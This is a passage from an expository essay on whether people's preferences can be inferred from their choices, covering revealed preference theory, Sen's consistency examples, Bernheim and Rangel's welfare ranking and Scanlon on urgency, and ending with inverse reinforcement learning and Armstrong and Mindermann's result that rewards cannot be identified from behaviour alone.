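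This answers the charge of self-explanation, but it answers the complaint about causes only for people who accept explanations that don't give causes. The ranking unifies the farmer's cuts equally well whether he cares more about brandy than parrots or is following the order his father taught him. A neighbour who asks why he gave up the parrots probably wants to know which of these was the reason. An economist's forecasts are the same whether or not she counts her summary of his choices as an explanation.

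### Describing what Sam chose

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes part of the argument from belief. She accepts that economists have to take account of some mental states when they describe a person's options, which she calls a limited mentalism, but maintains that preferences between those options can still be patterns of choice. Beck quotes her two conditions on how options should be described. The description must be consistent with what the person believes about the option, provided that the person's beliefs are consistent with one another. It must also include any feature the person perceives if, in some situation, they would choose differently depending on whether they believed the feature was there.

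On this account, Sam chose a spoonful of what she took to be avocado, and the economist has no reason to expect her to choose wasabi. If Sam would eat avocado as readily from a blue bowl as from a white one, the economist can ignore the colour of the bowl. The economist also does not need to know why Sam likes avocado. Thoma sees this as an advantage because economists can leave such questions to psychologists, avoid relying on doubtful theories of how people decide, and apply the same theory to people who decide in different ways.

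Beck objects that Thoma still relies on Sam's motives without calling them motives. Sam's choices depend on whether she thinks the paste is avocado, and not on the colour of the bowl, because she cares whether it is avocado and doesn't care about the colour. An economist who works out which features to include in the description of her options has therefore worked out what she cares about. Economists who follow Thoma's conditions would look for the same information as economists who openly describe options by what people's preferences track.

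If Beck is right, however, the objection would not change the economists' predictions, because both groups would describe Sam's options in the same way. They would disagree only about whether they had avoided appealing to motives.

Thoma's proposal is harder to combine with the thesis that choices are the only evidence economists should use. The economist has to find out that Sam mistook the paste for avocado, which she cannot do from the choice alone. She could ask Sam or watch Sam's face. The philosopher Francesco Guala thinks that behaviourists who appeal to beliefs in this way have given up their original aim of doing without psychological concepts. Thoma replies that the core motivations for revealed preference theory survive.

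### Neighbourhoods, firms and an ant

In her 2023 paper, Vredenburgh argues that behavioural preferences can be causes. She concedes that a person's reasons often explain a single choice better than those preferences do, but she claims that patterns of behaviour can explain what happens when many people choose.

Vredenburgh's main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. In her version, dogs and cats live on a grid, with at most one animal to a square. Each animal has a threshold, say 40 per cent. It stays if at least that share of its neighbours are its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square where that would be true. A dog with eight neighbours stays if four of them are dogs and leaves if only three are. If the two groups are about the same size and share a threshold, she reports, the animals end up mixed when the threshold is below a third and segregated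 when it is above. So animals with a threshold of 40 per cent can end up segregated even though they would be content to live in a minority.

The threshold is a preference in the behaviourist's sense, because having it just means staying or moving according to this rule. Vredenburgh assumes that one thing causally explains another if changing the first would change the second. Changing the thresholds changes the pattern on the grid, so the thresholds explain it. She considers the objection that no one could change people's thresholds alone. A programme of education, for instance, might make some people more tolerant and others less. She replies that the change only has to be logically possible, as when we explain the tides by the position of the Moon, which no one can move.

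This explanation is not circular, because each threshold describes what one animal would do and the segregation results from what all of them do together.

Vredenburgh then argues that patterns of behaviour sometimes explain a result better than states of mind do. This may happen when different states of mind lead to the same behaviour and the same result. People may leave a street because they are racist, or because they want at least a few neighbours like themselves, and the street becomes segregated in either case. Similarly, farmers may give up their parrots because they care little about them or because their fathers taught them to, and in a bad year the parrot dealer loses his customers either way.

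Patterns may also explain better when researchers cannot separate people's contribution to an outcome from that of their surroundings, as in some simulations of financial markets. Vredenburgh adds cases in which the surroundings leave people little choice. For example, a firm in a competitive market has to pursue profit to survive, whatever its managers are like. She borrows Herbert Simon's example of an ant walking home across a beach. The ant's path is complicated because the surface of the beach is complicated, and someone who knows the beach and where the ant is going needs to know little else about the ant to explain its path.

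These explanations are useful, but they require conditions that make it hard to find out which wants are urgent. An economist who wants to know what the farmer cares about cannot treat his possible reasons as interchangeable. The less choice his surroundings leave him, the less she can learn about him from what he cuts.

Beck considers whether the same approach to causes could help behaviourists explain the choices of a single person. In expected utility theory, someone who prefers coffee to tea must also prefer a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. A behaviourist might say that choosing the coffee causes her to choose the toss for coffee. To test this, we would have to change her first choice and nothing else, for example by guiding her hand to the tea. She would still want coffee and would still choose the toss for coffee, so the first choice did not cause the second. Both came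 from something that moving her hand did not change, and that behaviourists leave out of their definition of preference.

### Preferences as states of mind

Dietrich and List think that economists should treat preferences much as physicists treat electrons. Physicists cannot see electrons directly, only the vapour trails they leave in a cloud chamber, but they believe in electrons because their best theories require them. Dietrich and List argue that the best theories of economic decisions likewise include something that plays the role of preferences, which move people to act, and something that plays the role of beliefs, which represent the world to them. Playing such a role is at least a sign of being a mental state, so economists should accept these states as real, at least provisionally, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. This would be so even if choices were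 their only evidence, just as archaeologists dig up pots but form theories about the people who used them.

The comparison between preferences and electrons is weakest where a ranking adds nothing to the choices. Dietrich and List describe an ideal case in which a person's choices meet all the usual conditions of rationality and fit exactly one ranking. A behaviourist can then treat the ranking as shorthand for the choices and make no mistake about what the person will do. Physicists have more reason to believe in electrons than the behaviourist has to believe in the ranking, because they can detect electrons in several independent ways. The mink experiment comes closer to the physicists' position because it measured hormones as well as choices.

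Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, describes a preference as a mental state, a *total subjective comparative evaluation*. It is comparative because it ranks one option against another. It is subjective because it is a state of the person, which causes her choices together with her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. It is total because it takes in everything she considers relevant. If the farmer keeps the parrots because he promised his late wife that he would, the promise counts towards his preference just as his pleasure in the birds does.

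Hausman's view does not by itself make an explanation informative. Beck points out that if preferences already include every relevant consideration, it is almost true by definition that people with correct beliefs choose what they prefer. Saying that the farmer gave up the parrots because he ranked them lowest, all things considered, then explains little about that one choice, even if the ranking is a real state of his mind.

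Economists can explain more when they cite preferences for something other than the act itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated. An economist explains a player's defection by how the player ranks the four possible outcomes. But the player never chooses among those outcomes, because the outcome also depends on the other player. Beck thinks behaviourists will struggle to restate this explanation, since the player makes no choices between outcomes that the ranking could describe.

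Thoma has also argued, in another paper that Beck discusses, that people seldom have the mental states that mentalists need. In her example, a woman drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist has to rank coffee above tea on a quiet day and tea above coffee before a meeting. But the woman probably formed no such detailed attitude, and on the quiet day she may have thought only that she liked coffee.

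Beck's answer uses *functionalism*, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a particular causal role, regardless of what it is made of. Something in the woman leads her to drink coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, and a functionalist can call that whole mechanism her preference even if she is not fully aware of it. Functionalists can also ignore how the mechanism works, so they share the advantages that Thoma claims for behaviourism. Thoma replies that citing such a mechanism explains nothing more, and that economists might as well do without it.

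Beck agrees that economists explain single choices less well than large sets of choices, because a utility function that fits a large set rules out every mechanism that could not have produced all the choices in it. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call this a *program explanation*, one that narrows down the possible causes without identifying the actual one.

Beck imagines an economist who sees the woman only on quiet days and concludes that she always ranks coffee above tea. This ranking summarises what she has done well, but it falsely describes the mechanism that produced her choices. The example works against a behaviourist who counts only actual choices. A behaviourist who also counts what she would choose before a meeting can call the ranking false for the same reason, and neither of them should use it to predict what she will drink on the morning of a meeting.

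Behaviourism and mentalism about preferences differ little once behaviourists include possible choices and mentalists include unconscious mechanisms. Vredenburgh considers the suggestion that her behavioural preferences are mental states of a loosely defined kind. She resists it partly because functionalists have to attribute minds to things that do not seem to have them, and partly because some of the patterns depend as much on people's surroundings as on the people. But the farmer will keep the brandy again next year whether we call his steady tendency to do so a behavioural preference or a mental state.

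### When the cause changes the forecast

However, the state of mind behind a pattern of choices can matter a good deal. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, he takes the medium one. If the large apple has gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices, because he prefers the medium apple to the small one only when the large one is available.

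The guest may be following a rule of politeness, or he may want his host to think well of him, and the economist cannot tell which from his choices at the table. She could ask him, or she could watch what he does when the host leaves the room. If he only wants approval, he will probably take the biggest apple then, whereas if he thinks it wrong to take the best one, he may still leave it. Watching him would give her another choice to study, but she would hardly think of doing so unless she had wondered about his motives.

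Guala describes two men who do not contribute to their neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony believes that no one else will give money, and he regrets that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs and would not contribute even if everyone else did. An economist who knows this can expect Tony to give once he learns that his neighbours are giving, and Vince to keep his money.

Beck argues that behaviourists lack a simple explanation of why Tony's regret should be evidence of what he will do. They could learn from earlier cases that people who express regret often contribute later, and use this as a rule of thumb. A mentalist can make the prediction without earlier cases, even about the first fair she comes across, because she takes the regret as a sign of what Tony wants.

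An economist who wants only to forecast what the farmer will give up can usually ignore whether he is following his own tastes or his father's order. But suppose the farmer finds an old letter in which his father explains that he had always meant the brandy to go first. At the next bad harvest, the farmer has a reason to give up his brandy and keep the parrots only if he has been following his father's order.

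## When choices misstate what people want or need

A choice can mislead an economist even if the person who made it knew exactly what he was doing. Amartya Sen used several examples, including a polite guest who leaves the largest apple, to argue that economists cannot judge people's consistency from their choices alone. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he describes a woman at a dinner table who takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but would take that apple if there were a second. She breaks the weak axiom by choosing nothing over the apple in one case and the same apple over nothing in the other, even though she is following a single rule, never to take the last one.

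People may also learn something from the options they are offered. Sen imagines someone who would rather have tea with an acquaintance than go home, but goes home if the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer has changed his opinion of the acquaintance, though he likes tea as much as before.

An economist could remove the contradiction in the woman's choices at the dinner table by counting "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options, much as Thoma counts Sam's wasabi as the avocado Sam mistook it for. But the economist has to know something about the woman's manners before saying that the number of apples matters.

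In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished two reasons for putting other people first. Someone acts from *sympathy* if other people's troubles make him unhappy, so that he feels better when he helps. He acts from *commitment* if he helps because he thinks it right, even if he ends up worse off. In Sen's example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says he would have taken the small one, and the second points out that this is the one he has. But the first boy would have taken the small apple only because he thought he should, and he would have enjoyed the large one more.

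The order in which a household cuts back can also be a poor guide to what its members need. A father who gives up his own dinners before his children's schoolbooks ranks the books higher, all things considered. An economist can predict his next cut from that ranking, but she would be wrong to conclude that going hungry does him little harm.

### Choices that depend on the frame

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to use conflicting choices without first working out what the person wanted. For each choice, the economist records the options he had and what they call the ancillary condition, which Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant call the *frame*. The frame is anything about the situation that may affect his choice but that someone choosing on his behalf would ignore, such as the order of the options, a number he has just heard, or the *default*, which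 is the option he gets if he does nothing. The economist ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any frame.

Suppose the farmer gets one item a month from a grocer, who sends him a form with one item already ticked. He can leave the tick or move it.

| Items on the form | Ticked in advance | The farmer orders |
|---|---|---|
| Brandy, cheese | Brandy | Brandy |
| Brandy, cheese | Cheese | Cheese |
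| Brandy, tobacco | Either | Brandy |
| Cheese, tobacco | Either | Cheese |
| All three | Brandy or tobacco | Brandy |
| All three | Cheese | Cheese |

The customer never orders tobacco when he could have brandy or cheese, so both rank above tobacco. He sometimes orders brandy when he could have cheese, and sometimes cheese when he could have brandy, so neither ranks above the other. If he forgets to return the form, the grocer has good reason not to send tobacco, but no reason from these orders to choose between brandy and cheese.

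The ranking can have gaps but never a cycle. Suppose brandy ranked above cheese, cheese above tobacco and tobacco above brandy. With all three on the form, the farmer could not order any of them, because each has another ranked above it. But he has to order something, so the cycle is impossible. This proof requires the economist to know what he would order from every set of items, including all three together. If she had seen only his choices from pairs, she could have found a cycle.

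The ranking can have gaps in odd places. Suppose there are no ticks, and he takes brandy over cheese, cheese over tobacco and tobacco over brandy, but takes brandy when all three are available. Brandy then ranks above cheese and cheese above tobacco, but brandy does not rank above tobacco, because he took tobacco when only those two were available.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other ranking of this kind can make more comparisons without implying that the person could have improved on something he chose. Their ranking is the ordinary revealed preference ranking when frames have no effect and his choices satisfy the usual axioms, and it is close to that ranking when frames have a small effect. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, for example, studied people whose choices depended on an arbitrary number brought to their attention but were otherwise orderly. Suppose the farmer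 would pay up to two florins for a jug of brandy after hearing a low number and up to four after a high one. He is better off with a jug at one florin and worse off with a jug at five, but his choices conflict at three. The less the number affects him, the narrower the range of prices at which his choices conflict.

The economist still has to decide what belongs to an option and what belongs to its frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A car's colour would, so it belongs to the option. The time of choice belongs to the frame, because an option could no longer be described as "chosen by the farmer a day in advance" if a planner chose for him. By this test, taking the last apple is partly a matter of the frame, since Sen's guest would not be greedy if her host put it on her plate. Her two choices then conflict, so the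 economist can't tell from them whether she would be better off with the apple, although her host could probably guess.

Bernheim and Rangel think choices may deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they reflect something else. Bernheim explains that their approach defines welfare directly in terms of choice because he sees serious difficulties both in inferring well-being from choices and in measuring it. They therefore accept the definitional circle deliberately. A single form on which the farmer ordered tobacco instead of brandy would still refute the claim that brandy ranks above tobacco. But however many forms he returns, the economist learns only what he reliably orders, and she needs a further argument to conclude that he wants brandy more urgently.

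### Which choices to discard

The economist can fill some of the gaps by leaving out choices she does not trust. If she discards every form with cheese ticked, brandy ranks above cheese. She might instead rely on the form with tobacco ticked, where he orders brandy and the tick favours neither brandy nor cheese. Either way, she has to assume that the ticks on some of the other forms misled him, and she cannot tell from his orders which ones did.

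Asking him which form he would rather fill in would not settle which of his choices she should respect, because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, his answer would be another choice made in its own frame. If she lets it overrule the others, she has to explain why it deserves more respect, and a further choice between choices would raise the same problem. Suppose a man decides on Thursday to have fruit on Friday, but on Friday he takes cake. He could say on Wednesday which decision should count, but he would be deciding without the cake in front of him, as he was on Thursday. Someone who thinks people appreciate cake properly only when it is in front of them has no reason to accept his answer.

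Keeping only the choices that fit together would not solve the problem. A single choice is always consistent, so an economist could always reach a consistent set by discarding enough choices. She would need some other reason to say that the farmer's orders with brandy ticked reflect his wants and his orders with cheese ticked are lapses.

Bernheim and Rangel allow evidence other than choices, but only about whether the person understood his options. In one of their examples, a man picks x when he hears both options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark or he is blind, his choice of x is the better guide to what he wants. They also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know the traffic comes from the right. They define a choice as a mistake if the person probably misunderstood his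 options when he made it and chooses differently when he understands them.

This is convincing for the pedestrians, because they avoid cars whenever they notice them. Addiction is a harder case. Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated use of a drug disrupts a brain system that forecasts rewards, so the user forecasts wrongly when he meets something he associates with the drug. They would discount what he chooses then and rely on the commitments he makes at other times. But to know that his forecasts are wrong, an economist needs some idea of how rewarding the drug really is to him, and she may not be able to learn this from a brain scan, even one that shows a faulty forecast.

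Economists who agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that only choices count as evidence would have to leave such conflicts unresolved. Bernheim and Rangel consider their concession mild because they use outside evidence only to decide which choices to respect. But as the forms show, this evidence can change the ranking, so the economist can no longer claim to have learned the ranking from choices alone.

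### Options that nobody noticed

In another of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a shopper buys strawberry jam whenever the shop has one other flavour but leaves with nothing when it has thirty. These choices don't show whether she prefers strawberry jam to nothing, because she has chosen each over the other. She may have given up before she noticed the strawberry.

In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay show how to infer from a person's choices what he noticed. They assume that he picks the best option he notices but may overlook others. If he takes brandy when cheese is also on the shelf, his choice does not show that he prefers brandy, because he may not have seen the cheese. They also assume that removing an option he has not noticed does not change which options he notices. In symbols, if Γ(S) is what he notices in a set S, then Γ(S) = Γ(S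 without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

Suppose the farmer takes brandy from a shelf of brandy, cheese and tobacco. The grocer then removes the cheese, and the farmer takes tobacco. If he had overlooked the cheese, removing it would not have changed what else he noticed, and he would have taken brandy again. He must therefore have noticed the cheese and preferred the brandy to it. The economist still does not know how the farmer ranks brandy against tobacco, since he may have missed the tobacco the first time or the brandy the second. He might have missed the brandy, for example, if he had first seen it only because it stood next to the cheese.

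The assumption about attention is plausible for someone who looks only at the first page of search results, because removing a product from the tenth page doesn't change the first. It is less plausible for someone choosing from a shelf of thirty jams, where a jar she never looked at may add to the clutter that makes her overlook the strawberry jam.

Choices can also refute the theory. Suppose the farmer went to another shop, took cheese from a shelf that included brandy, and took something else once the brandy was gone. The theory would then imply that he prefers cheese to brandy as well as brandy to cheese. Without such a contradiction, the inference avoids circularity by relying on the assumption about attention, which the economist could check separately by recording where the farmer looks.

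With this method, the economist learns only from behaviour that the usual tests count as inconsistent. If removing an option the farmer did not choose never changes his choice, he may have noticed only the item he took each time. His choices would then fit any ranking, including one in which he would have liked everything else better.

The method also goes wrong with Sen's polite guest, who takes the medium apple only when there is a large one. The economist would conclude that he noticed the large apple and preferred the medium one. He did notice the large apple, but he took the medium one to be polite.

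### Preferences that follow choices

An option someone rejected can also affect what he does later. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, describe people who change what they want to justify what they have done. In their main example, adapted from Richard Thaler, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away. There is a snowstorm on the day of the game, but he drives there anyway. He would have stayed at home if the ticket had been free.

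They give Bob two aims. He wants to do well by his original preferences, and he wants to have chosen well by some set of preferences that he could reasonably claim to have. In their example, he has bought a $100 ticket to a game that is originally worth $180 to him, and the drive through snow costs him $200. He is $100 down if he stays at home and $120 down if he goes. If he stays, buying the ticket was plainly a mistake, but if he goes, he can tell himself that the game is worth $300 or more, which would make both the ticket and the drive sensible.

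Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight he gives to justifying himself. Staying at home has a value of −100, because he loses $100 by his original preferences and, looking back, also falls $100 short of the best he could have done. Going has a value of −120(1 − γ), because he loses $120 by his original preferences but has nothing to regret. He therefore goes if γ is more than 1/6.

An economist who saw only that he drove to the game would think he wanted to see it more than he wanted to avoid the storm. She could make the same mistake about a farmer who gave up brandy before his parrots because he had paid a lot for the parrots and didn't want to admit he had wasted his money. A farmer with the same original tastes who had been given his parrots might give them up first.

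The theory predicts that Bob will stay at home if he got the ticket free and lost $100 on an unusually high electricity bill, because he has no choice of his own to justify. It also predicts that he will stop putting money into a losing financial investment. Nobody can reasonably claim to prefer less money, so he has no way to make continuing look sensible. These predictions distinguish the theory from the explanation that people hate waste.

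Eyster and his colleagues prove that if people behave in this way, an economist who sees enough of their choices can work out both their original preferences and the ones they are willing to adopt. She avoids circularity by comparing what they do after a mistake with what they do when they have nothing to justify. But she needs to see them choose between sets of lotteries, with news arriving between the first choice and the second, and households rarely face choices structured this way.

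### Quick choices and slow ones

People also choose differently from one occasion to the next for no obvious reason. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer show in *Time Will Tell* (2021) that a person may not prefer the good he chooses more often. They suppose that each time he chooses, he perceives the true gap in value between the two goods plus an error that averages zero. If the farmer picks brandy over cheese 60 times in 100, the brandy might seem better by 1 on those 60 occasions, and the cheese better by 4 on the other 40. The cheese is then better by 1 on average, even though he picks brandy more often.

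Economists usually rule this out by assuming that errors of a given size are equally likely in both directions. Alós-Ferrer and his colleagues instead use decision times, assuming that a person decides faster when he perceives a larger gap. In the example, he would pick the cheese quickly and the brandy slowly, so the economist would have reason not to rely on the count.

Their result concerns how many times he has picked each good by any given moment. Here are two farmers who both pick brandy 60 times in 100:

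| Choices made within | First farmer: brandy | First farmer: cheese | Second farmer: brandy | Second farmer: cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 seconds | 50 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| 3 seconds | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

If brandy is also ahead at every moment between those in the table, the first farmer prefers brandy, whatever the pattern of his errors. The economist cannot tell which the second farmer prefers without assuming more about his errors, because cheese is ahead at first.

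The proof is short. Let D be the gap he perceives in favour of brandy, which is negative when the cheese seems better. Its average is

E[D] = ∫₀^∞ [P(D > s) − P(D < −s)] ds.

Since larger gaps mean faster decisions, each gap size *s* corresponds to a particular time. P(D > s) is the share of occasions on which he has picked brandy before that time, and P(D < −s) is the share on which he has picked cheese. If the share for brandy is never below the share for cheese and is sometimes above it, then the average gap, which is the true gap, is positive.

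If the economist assumes that the errors are symmetrical, she can also learn something about the size of the gaps, because the perceived gap is then larger than the true one half the time. Suppose the farmer chooses repeatedly between brandy and tobacco, and on half of all occasions he picks brandy within two seconds. Two seconds is then how long he takes when the perceived gap equals the true one. If it takes three seconds before he has picked cheese over tobacco on half of all occasions, brandy is further above tobacco than cheese is. The economist can conclude that he prefers brandy to cheese without ever offering him that choice. She has also compared the sizes of two gaps, which she could not do from the order of his cuts.

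Alós-Ferrer and his colleagues tried their methods on an earlier experiment in which people chose between snacks, and report that the methods predicted choices accurately. The assumption about speed also has support from outside the study of preferences. People take longer to judge which of two lines is longer when the lines are nearly equal, and the experimenter can measure the difference with a ruler. That evidence keeps the argument from being circular, provided people choose between goods in much the same way as they compare lines.

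A farmer who reaches for the brandy out of habit might choose it quickly without seeing it as much better than the alternatives. If advertising always makes brandy seem better than it would prove to be, the error does not average out to zero, and measuring how long he takes to choose will not correct it.

### A monument or a meal

Even a method that corrected every mistake would show the economist only how a person ranks his own wants. T. M. Scanlon doubts that such a ranking can settle what people owe one another. He notes that moral arguments often depend on comparing what different people would gain or lose, whether they concern fair shares or the defence of rights. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) calls a standard for these comparisons *subjective* if it depends only on the preferences of the people affected, and *objective* otherwise. He thinks subjective standards give very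 unintuitive results.

Scanlon's best-known example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon allows that the man may have some claim on strangers for help with a project that matters so much to him. But he thinks this claim is weaker than the man's claim to help in getting enough to eat, even if the man gives the two equal weight and helping with either would burden others equally. Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, quotes the passage at length.

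An economist who watched this man cut back would see him give up food before the monument, so she would rank the monument higher. She would be right about what he wants, but a relief committee that followed her ranking would send him stone for the monument before it sent him food.

Someone who thinks preferences are the right standard could defend the committee. They could argue that if it is helping the man for his own sake, it should help with what he cares about, and that telling him he needs food more is presumptuous. He may also sell any food the committee sends and buy stone with the money.

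Bruenig objects to calling such help aid. He argues that a cash transfer is income the recipient is owed, just like a wage, and that if spending income on monuments is bad, the state should forbid it to everyone, rich and poor. This is a good argument against telling poor people how to spend money that is already theirs. But it does not settle how much each person is owed, and most people would want to know whether someone needs kidney dialysis before deciding that.

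The subjective standard also has trouble with expensive tastes. John Rawls imagined one person content with milk, bread and beans and another distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If justice requires equal satisfaction, the second person should have a larger income. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, thinks defenders of equal welfare can meet much of this objection by not compensating people for tastes they chose to develop. Scanlon replies that whether people chose their expensive tastes matters little, because such tastes are peripheral or idiosyncratic and so have no claim on others. Cohen defends his emphasis on choice but amends his view to accept part of Scanlon's case. The monument is a hard case for Cohen's approach, because the man may never have chosen his faith and may be unable to give it up.

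Some economists, such as Peter Hammond, accept part of Scanlon's criticism. In *Well-Being from One Economist's Perspective*, a reply to a later lecture by Scanlon, Hammond agrees that no single measure can show how well a person's life is going for him, guide those who want to help him, and also settle public policy. He proposes an index of "ethical value", which represents the decisions that would be right if they affected only that person. But somebody has to judge what is right before assigning numbers to the index, so an economist could not work them out from what the person buys.

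Objective standards may be circular too. Scanlon describes the reasons for using them as "inconclusive and possibly circular". Porter (2024), *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency*, reads Scanlon as counting an interest as urgent to the extent that its effect on our well-being changes the support others owe us. If that is what "urgent" means, the committee cannot explain why it owes the man food by saying that food is urgent. Porter objects instead that Scanlon treats urgency as the same thing as importance. Oxygen is always important to a patient's brain, but a nurse's reasons to restart the circulation become more urgent with every minute without blood flow. On Porter's own account, a matter is urgent if it requires us to stop deliberating and act.

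The committee could avoid circularity by judging urgency by the harm of going without, as Böhm-Bawerk did. But the man may answer that failing his god would harm him more than hunger. To send food anyway, the committee must either tell him that he is wrong or explain why strangers need not count everything he regards as a harm.

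## Inferring a person's goals from behaviour by machine

Engineers who want a machine to act for people can rarely write down everything a person wants, so some have tried, like economists, to infer it from what the person does, in their case with a program. The best-known method is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the engineer supplies a *reward function*, which gives a number to each state or action, and the program finds by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward over time. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed this, starting with the behaviour and looking for a reward function that would make it the best thing to do.

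She also needs a model of the person's surroundings that lists the states he can be in, the actions open to him, and the probability that each action will take him from one state to another. The farmer's state might be the contents of his barn and the animals he keeps. His *policy* is the rule for what he does in each state. His *discount factor*, γ, is the weight he gives to a reward next year compared with the same reward now.

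Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, liken the method to revealed preference and distinguish two reasons for using it. An engineer who wants a car to drive as well as a good driver can accept any reward function that produces good driving, even if the driver had different goals. If she wants a machine to help the farmer get what he wants, the reward function has to match his real wants, and she needs a reason to believe that it does.

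### Which rewards fit

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions fit a policy π. In the form given by Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(Pπ − Pₐ)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each state. Pπ tabulates the probabilities of moving between states when the person follows his policy, and Pₐ tabulates them when he takes action a instead. I is the identity matrix. (I − γPπ)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward he can expect from each state if he keeps to his policy. The inequality means that he could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to his policy.

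Suppose the farmer has one spare sack each year, uses it for either brandy or parrots, and always chooses brandy. If he chose parrots one year, he would get the reward for parrots instead of the reward for brandy, and later years would be unaffected. Ng and Russell's condition then reduces to R(brandy) ≥ R(parrots). Rewards of 1 and 0, 100 and 99, or 0 and 0 all satisfy it.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition for any policy in any environment, because it makes the left-hand side zero. A person who gains nothing from any outcome cannot do better by acting differently. Economists faced the same problem with a utility function that gives every basket the same number, and they excluded it by assuming local non-satiation. Amin and Singh point out that no amount of further observation will exclude the zero reward.

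Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the most. This rules out a reward of zero for everything, but it sets the strength of the preference without evidence. If rewards have to lie between 0 and 1, the farmer's brandy gets 1 and his parrots get 0, whether he loves brandy or barely prefers it.

Amin and Singh hoped to do better by watching the same person in several environments. They proved that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities needs only a small number of environments to recover everything about a non-constant reward function except its zero and unit. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 then count as the same as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The method resembles the economist's lotteries. She placed the lamp between the coat and the parrot by offering a choice between the lamp and a gamble that gave the coat with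 probability *p* and otherwise the parrot. An environment makes the same offer if one action leads to the lamp and another leads to the coat with probability *p* and otherwise to the parrot. Each offer can halve the range of possible values for the lamp, so ten offers can place it to within about a thousandth of the distance from parrot to coat.

The proof requires the person to behave optimally in every environment. Economists made a similar assumption when they used Afriat's theorem to find a utility function for a set of purchases.

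### Wants and how people act on them

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that people act optimally. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, good and bad. An engineer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

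Here are three farmers who all keep the brandy and drop the parrots:

| Farmer | Reward for brandy | Reward for parrots | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 4 | 1 | Keeps whatever has the higher reward |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −4 | −1 | Keeps whatever has the lower reward |
| Rule-follower | 0 | 0 | Keeps the brandy, whatever the rewards |

The anti-rational farmer would rather have the parrots, but he reliably does the opposite of what would suit him. The third farmer wants nothing at all. If we also give all three the same complete set of values or rules for every other choice, they will behave identically everywhere.

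Armstrong and Mindermann give a one-line proof that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. For any policy, there is a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is.

Watching the farmer in more environments does not help, because the theorem holds even when the engineer knows what the farmer would do in every state. A test of consistency does not help either, because all three farmers make the same purchases at the market, so if the rational one passes GARP, the other two do too.

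If a machine has to act for the farmer without knowing what he wants, no cautious policy can make up for its ignorance. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the reward someone loses because a machine did not do the best thing for him. If every reward function is possible, then for any policy there is a reward function under which the regret is at least half the worst possible. Suppose the machine can bring the farmer either brandy or parrots. One is worth 1 to him and the other −1, but the machine doesn't know which. If it brings the wrong one, he loses 2. If it tosses a coin, he loses 1 on average, and no other rule guarantees a smaller average loss.

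The perfectly anti-rational farmer is hard to take seriously. A functionalist, who calls a state of mind a preference if it plays the right part in causing behaviour, could say that this farmer is just the rational one with the signs reversed. This is a good reason to dismiss him, but it relies on a theory of what wants are rather than on his behaviour. It also doesn't settle more ordinary cases. A farmer may keep the brandy because he enjoys it, or because he is addicted to it and would be happier with the parrots. Each explanation fits a different pair of reward function and planner.

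### Choosing the simplest explanation

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the engineer can't use this preference to dismiss the strange farmers as unnecessarily complicated. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them.

Suppose the shortest program for everything the farmer does is 1,000 lines long. Any planner and reward function that produce his behaviour can be turned into such a program by adding one line that runs the planner on the rewards, so their description cannot be much shorter than 1,000 lines. The rule-follower's planner is the 1,000-line program itself, and setting all his rewards to zero takes another line or so. Treating the farmer as a rule-follower is therefore about as simple as any explanation of him could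 be.

Another explanation of this kind gives the farmer a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, along with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. It is just as short and useless, and amounts to Sweezy's "each individual acts as he acts" written as a reward function.

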